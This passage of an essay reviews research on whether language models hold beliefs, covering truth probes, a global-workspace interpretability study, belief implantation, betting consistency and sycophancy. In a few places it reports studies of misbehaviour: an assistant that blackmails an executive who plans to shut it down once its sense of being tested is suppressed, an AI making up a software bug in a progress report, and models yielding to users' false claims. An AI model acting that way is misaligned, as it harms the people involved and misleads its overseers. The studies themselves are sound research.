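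Goldstein and Levinstein accept that robot vacuum cleaners may meet some of the same conditions, though less fully than models do. Bibliotechnists can therefore agree that models represent the world and still keep most of their view, as long as representing something requires less than believing it.

### Looking for truth inside a model

A model that processes the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1574" may represent what it says, just as a person can understand the sentence without accepting it. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model with beliefs might also need some internal way of marking claims as true or false, which it then uses in deciding what to write. Researchers look for such a mark with a truth probe:

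1. Write a large number of statements, half of them true ("Paris is in France") and half false ("Paris is in Japan").
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually after the last word. This gives a list of numbers, h, for each statement.
3. Fit a classifier, which multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights and b is a constant, the probability that the statement is true is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b)). The fitting procedure adjusts w and b until this is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones.
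4. Test the classifier on other kinds of statement, such as statements about chemistry or statements containing "not".

The last step matters most. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 95 out of 100 new statements about cities. It may be detecting a mark of truth, or only that "Paris" and "France" go together. In the second case, it will also classify "Paris is not in France" as true, and it might get only 5 out of 100 negated statements right.

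In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell argued that probes of this kind could detect when a model's statements were false. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid using labelled examples by looking for a feature of the activations that assigns probabilities to a statement and its negation so that the two add up to 1, as probabilities of truth should.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024) that both methods fail to generalise in basic ways. For example, probes trained on ordinary statements did badly on negated ones. Looking for probabilities that add up to 1 also has a problem in principle, because properties other than truth fit the same pattern. If most people would say that red makes bulls angry, most people would not say the opposite. A probe could therefore pass this test by detecting what people tend to say instead of what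 the model takes to be true. These results concern early probes and the models of the time, so they don't show that current models lack an internal marker of truth.

Herrmann and Levinstein then proposed standards for calling an inner state a belief. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, list them as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the states should be right about most things the model could have learned. They should be consistent, so that the model doesn't mark both a statement and its negation as true. The same sort of state should work across subjects, such as geography and chemistry. And the model should use these states to produce its output.

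A well-edited encyclopedia could do well on the first three criteria, since its articles would be mostly right, consistent with each other and written to the same conventions on every subject. A successful truth probe might therefore show only that a model stores claims with something like a "reliable" label. The encyclopedia fails on use, because it doesn't draw conclusions from its articles. To show that a model is different, researchers would have to change the label on a claim and find that the model stopped drawing conclusions from it. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Herrmann and Levinstein considered the evidence on whether models have beliefs inconclusive.

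### One concept with several uses

Some of the best evidence about use comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. The study was inspired by a neuroscience theory that most processes in the brain run separately and unconsciously, but a small amount of information enters a "global workspace", where many processes can use it. This is the information that people can report and reason about.

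Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. Their method measures how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the activations at the final layer, from which the model picks words. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h(final) ÷ ∂h(layer).

Applying J to the activations from a new text gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. A high score means that activations like these generally dispose the model to say the word, now or later. The averaging picks out concepts that the model could talk about in many contexts, not only in the text at hand. At any point about 25 words have clearly raised scores, and the patterns for these words account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

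When Sonnet 4.5 processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" got a high score in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the other activations unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new word 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

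Swapping the animals took effect at an earlier stage of processing than swapping the numbers did, so the model seems to have used the animal to find the number. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that the pattern for "ant" contains some of the pattern for "6".

The researchers also tried the same swap with different questions. After they swapped "France" for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked for France's. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 attempts, or 101 when they doubled its strength. Many of the failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present.

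A single change inside the model affected several answers, which did not happen in the library with one altered biography. But a bibliotechnist can compare the model to a database. If someone changes the key in a query from "France" to "China", the capital, language and continent all change because the database stores them together. A better test would involve something that nobody has stored. A user could invent a travel agency that takes 10 per cent off trips to France and 25 per cent off trips to China, then ask what a £400 trip to the country with the Eiffel Tower would cost. If swapping France for China inside the model changed the answer from £360 to £300, the model would be combining the altered concept with a rule it had just been given.

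Another experiment shows that a model can use the same information in two separate ways. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then identified the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected French sentences inserted into the text. The results were similar for all eight passages they tried.

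It's hard to say what the model believed about the language of the passage. A person who thought it was in French wouldn't carry on in Spanish. But people's reports don't always match their behaviour either. Some patients with damage to visual parts of the brain say they can't see an object, but guess its location correctly more often than chance would predict. A representationalist could say that only the state behind the model's answers was a belief, and that its writing relied on something more automatic.

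Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the ten strongest of these patterns at each word, leaving out those for words the model was about to say. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions dropped almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice tests hardly changed. Anthropic says in its summary that recalling simple facts doesn't involve the workspace, although the suppression also made the model much worse at trivia questions it had to answer in its own words. If the summary is broadly right, bibliotechnism is most plausible for the usual examples of a model's knowledge, such as the capital of France. The model may retrieve these almost as one looks up an entry, but the comparison is less apt when it has to work something out.

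A model can have a concept in its workspace without believing anything about it. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" got a high score, but thinking of an orange doesn't involve taking anything to be true. Gurnee and colleagues add that their method reveals a "bag of concepts" without showing how the model connects them. High scores for "Shakespeare", "born" and "1574" would be consistent with the model accepting that Shakespeare was born in 1574, denying it or wondering about it. To find beliefs, researchers would need to identify what differs inside a model between supposing something for a story and relying on it to answer a serious question.

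Anthropic invited outside comments on the study, including one from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who replicated some of the findings on a model with publicly available parameters. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, call the discovery a landmark. But they warn against drawing close parallels with the human mind, partly because the model has no lasting memory of events.

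### Changing a fact for good

Swapping "France" for "China" affects a model only while the researchers keep intervening. Most human beliefs last much longer. Philosophers call beliefs dispositional if we keep them even when we aren't thinking about them, and occurrent when they are active. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's dispositional representations would be in its parameters and its occurrent ones in its activations.

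The distinction matters because of an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton, which supports a requirement like Shanahan's that believers be able to revise their beliefs:

1. Someone who believes something ought to change their mind if they get strong evidence against it.
2. Nobody ought to do something that they are unable to do.
3. Therefore, anyone who has a belief is able to change it in response to evidence.

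A trained model's parameters don't change when a user corrects it, but its activations do. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that, even if Helton is right, a model could have occurrent beliefs without having dispositional ones. On this view, the parameters would be like a library, and only the activations would be candidates for belief. This would only partly support bibliotechnists, who deny that models have beliefs of either kind.

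Researchers can change a model's parameters either by editing them directly, as Kevin Meng and colleagues did in 2022, or by training the model on documents that assert something false. Suppose they use training to implant the claim that Shakespeare was born in 1574. If the model then gives that year in 95 out of 100 answers but still says that he was 36 in 1600, they have probably only replaced one stored sentence with another. If it usually says that he was 26, the change has spread to a related claim. This test works only if the training documents don't mention his age, since otherwise the model could have learned that answer separately.

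A good reference system could even use the implanted birth date in simple sums. Shakespeare's marriage would be a harder test, because the implanted date would make him about eight when he married Anne Hathaway in 1582. A system can store both dates and report each of them. Someone who believed both would see a problem when the two came up together, and would give up one or look for an explanation. If a model did this without a prompt that pointed out the conflict, it would be much harder to describe the implanted claim as merely stored information.

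Gurnee and colleagues report implanting principles rather than facts and seeing the change spread. They interrupted conversations in which Haiku 4.5 was working on a task, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that discussed honesty and other ethical principles. They then tested it, without interruptions, in situations where an AI had failed to find a software bug and had made one up. They asked for a progress report and scored it from 0 for a full admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real.

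The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The patterns for words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more active in the model while it read the situation. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for 176 such words, the score rose back to 0.22. Doing the same to the original model had no effect. On a second test, in which the model had hidden instructions to deceive a user, suppressing such patterns reversed a smaller part of the improvement.

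A bibliotechnist can't easily say that the model was only looking up what it had stored about honesty, because what it had learned to say in one situation changed what it did in another. They could say instead that the training made the model more likely to write like an honest person. Since principles aren't claims about how things are, the change might also be better evidence of the model's desires or habits than of its beliefs.

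### From inner states to action

Representationalists don't think a belief can exist without any connection to desires and action, and Goldstein and Levinstein are undecided about the action part. As evidence in favor, they cite an experiment with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. An early version of ChatGPT offered more after it had played the recipient. They find more striking evidence in coding agents, which plan long tasks and try something else when a plan fails.

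However, they give three reasons for caution about such agents. The goals come from the user, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour may result from a patchwork of competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. The first reason seems weak, because employees also get many of their goals from other people. The second would at most make an agent's beliefs short-lived. The third is more serious, because it would help explain why a model's behaviour changes so much from one prompt to another.

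Gurnee and colleagues give an example of an inner state that seems to guide action. They had Sonnet 4.5 play an assistant with access to a company's emails, which showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down the same day. While the model read the emails, "fake" and "fictional" got high scores. Suppressing the patterns for 28 such words and parts of words reduced the share of runs in which the model's output described the situation as a test from 71 to 3 per cent. The model never tried to blackmail the executive without this intervention, but did so in 13 of 180 runs with it.

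The training data didn't include the fact that these particular emails were fake, so the model had to work this out from the emails. Doing so changed its behavior, which is close to what a representationalist requires of a belief. The effect was fairly small, though, since the model still refused to commit blackmail in 167 of the runs, mostly for ethical reasons. Suppressing 28 patterns at once may also have affected more than its suspicion that it was being tested.

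A bibliotechnist would probably reply that the suspicion belonged to the assistant character the model was playing. Researchers could test this by asking the model to play a gullible employee in the same company. If "fake" still got a high score while the employee wrote as though everything were real, the suspicion would belong to something other than the character.

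## Whether models behave as if they held stable beliefs

Besides looking for beliefs inside a model, researchers can check whether its behaviour is consistent. If a model believes that a patient probably has kidney disease, it should give a high figure when asked how likely the disease is, recommend a test, and accept a fair bet on the result, however the questions are worded. A library doesn't have to be consistent in this way. One book may recommend testing everyone over 60 while another calls such tests a waste of money, so what a reader concludes depends on which book she opens.

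In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that language models often completed the same factual statement differently when the wording changed. Peter Hase and colleagues concluded in a 2023 paper that models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine newer models about 500 cases in each of three subjects. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read the materials for a social-science experiment and predicted whether one group would give a higher average answer than the other.

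Each case came with sixteen separate prompts. Three asked for the likelihood of something as a number, as a range, or in words such as "somewhat likely". The other thirteen asked for decisions. In the patient's case, one asked only whether to screen him. Four gave a rule, such as screening anyone whose probability of disease is at least 20 per cent. Four offered a bet, and four specified how much worse it would be to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one.

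Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number for each case could account for all sixteen answers. They call this number z and interpret it as the model's degree of belief, from 0 to 1. The probability that the model states must equal z on average, and for each type of decision,

log-odds of saying yes = α + β × log(z ÷ (1 − z)),

where α and β depend on the prompt and β must be positive. This restriction is important, because with a flexible enough formula a single number could encode any behaviour at all. A positive β means that a model can't become less willing to screen patients as its belief that they are ill gets stronger.

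They fitted the formula to most of the cases. For each remaining case, they estimated z from some of the model's answers and predicted the others. The score is how often the formula ranks a patient the model chose to screen above one it did not, so guessing would give 0.5. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Less capable models did much worse. Using two numbers per case instead of one made almost no difference.

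A model might, however, have learned a separate habit for each kind of question. To check this, Smolin and Wilder also fitted the link between z and decisions on two subjects and applied it to the third. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models, even when the type of decision was also new, but got significantly worse for weaker models.

Smolin and Wilder conclude that highly capable models are usefully described as having beliefs, while less capable ones may not be. (They call the less capable models "early", but they ranked models by capability, not date.) They add that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. For example, a simple program that calculated a patient's risk, printed it and recommended screening above some cutoff would fit their formula very well without having any beliefs, though it could not answer questions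 about unrelated subjects.

The answers might also agree only because obvious features of the case favor the same conclusion. For example, even a system that handles the two questions separately will give an elderly patient with diabetes a high probability and recommend screening.

Another of Smolin and Wilder's experiments partly addresses this. They had two of the models reason about the same case several times, then asked further questions after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers that followed the same reasoning also generally predicted each other better than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. The patient's age can't explain this, because it was the same throughout. But the answers may have been consistent only because of the text already in the conversation,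 as with Lu's supposed job at Harvard.

### When a probability and a bet clash

One of the profiles in the study describes a 70-year-old man who reports no diabetes or high blood pressure. Suppose that a model puts his probability of kidney disease at 25 per cent. The bets pay r points if he has the disease and cost 1 point if he doesn't, so the expected gain is

0.25 × r − 0.75 × 1.

This comes to −0.25 points when r is 2, 0.25 when r is 4, 1.5 when r is 9 and 4 when r is 19. To gain points on average, a model should decline the first bet and accept the other three. A bet is worth taking if the probability is above 1 ÷ (r + 1), which is a third when r is 2 and a fifth when r is 4. Smolin and Wilder matched the rules and the costs to the same cutoffs, so the answer "25 per cent" implies twelve decisions.

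Now suppose the model follows the 20 per cent rule and screens the man, but declines the bet with r = 4. Its answers clash, and how much this matters depends on what it does in other cases. If it accepts and declines such bets haphazardly, we can't predict its bets from its stated probability. If instead it usually declines this bet when its probability is below 40 per cent and accepts when it is above, we can still predict its bets from its beliefs. With a β of 2, the formula would then give it a 20 per cent chance of accepting at a probability of 25 per cent, and an 84 per cent chance at 60 per cent. It would usually need better odds than the arithmetic requires, as cautious people do.

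Smolin and Wilder found systematic clashes of this kind in weaker models, which often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent rule. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. The probability those models stated also had, on its own, over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all their other answers together, so it is a good guide to what they will do.

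*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion. The models could often state their uncertainty accurately, but they acted as if mistakes carried almost no penalty, even when the penalty was severe. An interpretationist could attribute this to strange desires rather than missing beliefs, since a model that cared more about answering than about its score would behave the same way. This reply is fair only if the same desire also predicts what the model does elsewhere, because otherwise it just redescribes the behaviour it is meant to explain.

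### Choices and the reasons models give for them

Freedman and Toni start from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's "superficialism", the view that having a belief depends on stable patterns in outward behaviour, not on what the system is made of. They asked models to choose between two options, each with four qualities rated low, medium or high. For example, drugs were rated for efficacy, safety, durability and adherence, and the model had to choose the one that would do most for patients over five years. Other problems were about public policies and software. Neither option was ever better in every respect, so the model had to decide which qualities mattered more.

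Freedman and Toni used a model's choices in 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave to each quality. Suppose the weights are 1.2 for efficacy and 0.8 for safety. If drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy, one level worse on safety and otherwise equal, the log-odds of choosing A are 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, a probability of about 60 per cent, ignoring any general preference for the first option. Weights estimated this way correctly predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices on 100 new problems, compared with 69.2 per cent for a rule that weighted every quality equally.

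The models were worse at identifying which quality had mattered most to their choices. When Freedman and Toni asked for the single most important quality, the answer matched the one indicated by their weights only 61.0 per cent of the time. Some of the mismatches were close calls, and mismatches were much rarer when one quality clearly dominated. But in a follow-up experiment, they removed one quality at a time in 314 cases of disagreement. Removing the quality indicated by the weights changed the choice in 59.2 per cent of cases, while removing the one given in the model's answer changed it in only 36.0 per cent.

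The stated reasons weren't arbitrary, though. When Freedman and Toni replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging, the models named packaging as the most important quality in only 0.3 per cent of cases.

Freedman and Toni attribute only a weak form of "superficial belief" to the models, limited to decisions of this kind. Even in these decisions, any two of a model's choices on the same problem agreed only about 73 per cent of the time. The options or qualities were sometimes in a different order when the problem was repeated. It is unclear whether the weights represent beliefs about what helps patients or something closer to desires, though either would count against bibliotechnism.

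### Arguing a model out of arithmetic

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, look for a more demanding kind of belief, which they call "core" because a great deal else depends on it. They expect anyone with a core belief to keep it even when they can't answer an objection. For example, we wouldn't give up "2 + 2 = 4" merely because we had lost an argument about it, since counting, measuring and much else depend on it. By contrast, most of us would readily accept that a friend has moved out of Germany if someone told us so.

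The researchers tried to talk models out of five true claims: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. After a model rejected the false alternative, they pressed it in four ways: they told it that it knew nothing and only repeated its training data, appealed to friendship and trust, used its earlier concessions against it, and criticised its manner of arguing. They never offered evidence about the claim itself. A model "capitulated" if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement.

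Sokol and colleagues tested eight models in the autumn of 2025, and all of them eventually gave in, typically within three to eight turns. They repeated the exercise in February 2026 with eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Some of these resisted the appeals to friendship but gave in to other arguments. They first conceded that their confidence only reflected their training data, then applied this to particular facts, and finally withdrew the claim. Sokol and colleagues conclude that for present models it is "argument all the way down".

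They showed that models can be talked out of these claims, but not how often this happens. They held five conversations for each model and claim, and a model failed if it gave in during any of them. A model that gave in during only one conversation in ten would still have about a 41 per cent chance of failing (1 − 0.9⁵). Suspending judgement is also weak evidence of having lost a belief, since a student who admits in a philosophy seminar that she can't be certain the Earth is round will still book her flights as if it were.

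Some of the prompts nearly dictated the answer. One told the model to state "plainly", with no caveats, that the true claim was false, and a model might comply without any change in belief. Sokol and colleagues excluded answers that models presented as hypothetical, but they accept that they can't rule out unannounced pretence. It would help to know whether models returned to the truth a few turns later, but the paper describes the conversations in one place as ending at the first capitulation and in another as continuing for all twenty turns.

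### Why the results seem to conflict

Smolin and Wilder measured whether a model's answers to different questions fit together while the evidence stays the same, whereas Sokol and colleagues measured whether one answer survives pressure. The first set of results seems to support the view that models have beliefs, and the second seems to count against it, but someone can do well on the first test and badly on the second. Suppose a juror's estimate of the defendant's guilt, intended vote and private bet all agree at breakfast, but a forceful foreman has changed her mind by the evening. We would say that she was easily led, but we wouldn't conclude that she had believed nothing at breakfast.

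Freedman and Toni seem to disagree with Smolin and Wilder about how well models can report on themselves. But saying how likely something is differs from explaining why one made a choice, and people are often bad at explaining their choices. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice. Freedman and Toni also used fairly small models, so some of the difference may be due to capability.

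No model in these results answered as if it were opening books at random in a library full of contradictions. Even the models that ended up denying that the Earth is round began by firmly rejecting the claim that it is flat and giving evidence against it.

### Has the model changed its mind or only its answer?

Models also give up correct answers under much gentler pressure. Researchers call the tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. According to *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' incorrect opinions 63.7 per cent of the time on average, and one model did so 95.1 per cent of the time. This could mean that models readily change their beliefs, or that they say things they don't believe. (It could also mean that they had no beliefs in the first place.)

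Psychologists face the same problem with people. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked volunteers to compare the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer. Many volunteers gave the wrong answer too, but far fewer did so when they could write their answers privately. Most of those who went along with the group had apparently changed only what they said.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added the user's opinion that a wrong answer was right. They told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The opinion shifted the model's answers by about the same amount in both cases, so the models don't seem to have been agreeing just to please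 a user who would see the answer.

Models also changed their answers in response to claims from sources other than the user. An expert, a reference work or a search tool had more influence than the user, and a source had more influence when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source. Shapira and colleagues conclude that revising answers in response to new information is useful, and that this kind of sycophancy arises largely because models give the user's unsupported opinion too much weight when they do so.

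If they are right, sycophancy is closer to gullibility than to insincerity, and gullible people still have beliefs. But some of the evidence fits this account poorly. Shapira and colleagues also found that an unsupported claim had more influence when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. *When Truth Is Overridden* found that it made almost no difference whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert, which would be odd if models were weighing evidence. And if training instills a habit of agreeing with users, that habit might persist when no user is looking. Shapira and colleagues say they can't directly establish what a model "thinks" beyond its output.

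They also identified the 1,000 parameters that contributed most to sycophancy in two smaller models, about one in ten million, and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their other abilities stayed much the same. This suggests that deferring to users and learning from sources depend partly on the same parameters.

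Resisting pressure is not always a good sign. In one comparison, half the suggested answers were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 per cent of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5's rate rose only slightly, to 27 per cent, while Sonnet 5's rose to 98 per cent. Resistance also doesn't require beliefs, since a printed encyclopedia has none and its text doesn't change when a user disagrees with it.

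A better way to tell whether a model has changed its beliefs or only its speech would be to check whether the rest of its behaviour changes too. Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model agrees, and the user later asks for help planning a visit to the national parliament. If the model recommends a hotel in Canberra, it has probably changed only what it says. If it recommends a hotel in Sydney, the false claim is guiding its advice as a belief would. Smolin and Wilder's method could do this on a larger scale, by estimating z from a model's bets and decisions before and after the user gives an opinion.

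### How much coherence does belief require?

People contradict themselves too. The philosopher David Lewis, who lived in Princeton, once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs were in fragments, and that he relied on different fragments on different occasions. When he put them together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly from north-east to south-west.

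So having beliefs can't require complete consistency. Lewis differed from a library of conflicting books because each fragment of his beliefs guided what he did, and because he changed his mind once he noticed the conflict, whereas the books still contradict each other when placed side by side.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) treat coherence as a matter of degree. They used probes on the activations of twelve models, most of them from 2024, to estimate how probable each model took a claim to be, by itself and given another claim. For at most 0.21 per cent of the pairs of claims were the estimates fully coherent, meaning that they satisfied all the rules of the system of probability used, but the violations were usually small. In the typical model, making the probabilities coherent meant changing them by about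 1.5 percentage points for claims about where cities are and about 6 points for definitions of words.

Dies and colleagues also measured how well a model's belief holds up given other claims that the model accepts or leaves open. For example, the belief that Oslo is in Norway has a stability of 0.88 if it stays probable enough given 176 out of 200 such claims. That was a typical average for beliefs about cities, while beliefs about what drugs treat averaged 0.71. Stability didn't consistently increase with model size. When a user challenged the models, less stable beliefs shifted more than equally probable but more stable ones in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, although most of these differences were too uncertain to mean much individually. These figures depend on what the probes actually detect.

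Few studies directly compare the consistency of models and people. In a betting game described in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), two of the five models chose more consistently than people did, while the other three, like people, were more variable than those two. All five distorted probabilities more than people did. Sokol and colleagues didn't test people with their twenty turns of pressure, so we don't know how many people would still say the Moon landings happened after it.

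How much coherence belief requires also depends on what belief is. By interpretationist standards, Smolin and Wilder have a good case for the most capable models, at least in one-off judgements about uncertain facts. A superficialist can say that a system with only part of the usual pattern is a borderline case, and a representationalist will also want to look inside the model. But none of them can reasonably exclude models just for betting too cautiously or giving in to a persistent user, because the same standard would exclude many people.

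A fairer test would be whether models repair contradictions as Lewis did. Besides running the test with Shakespeare's marriage, researchers could scatter three claims like Lewis's through a long description of an invented town, check that a model relies on each when giving directions, and then ask it to draw a map. If the model changed its directions to fit the map without any hint, its behavior would be much more like Lewis's than like a library's.
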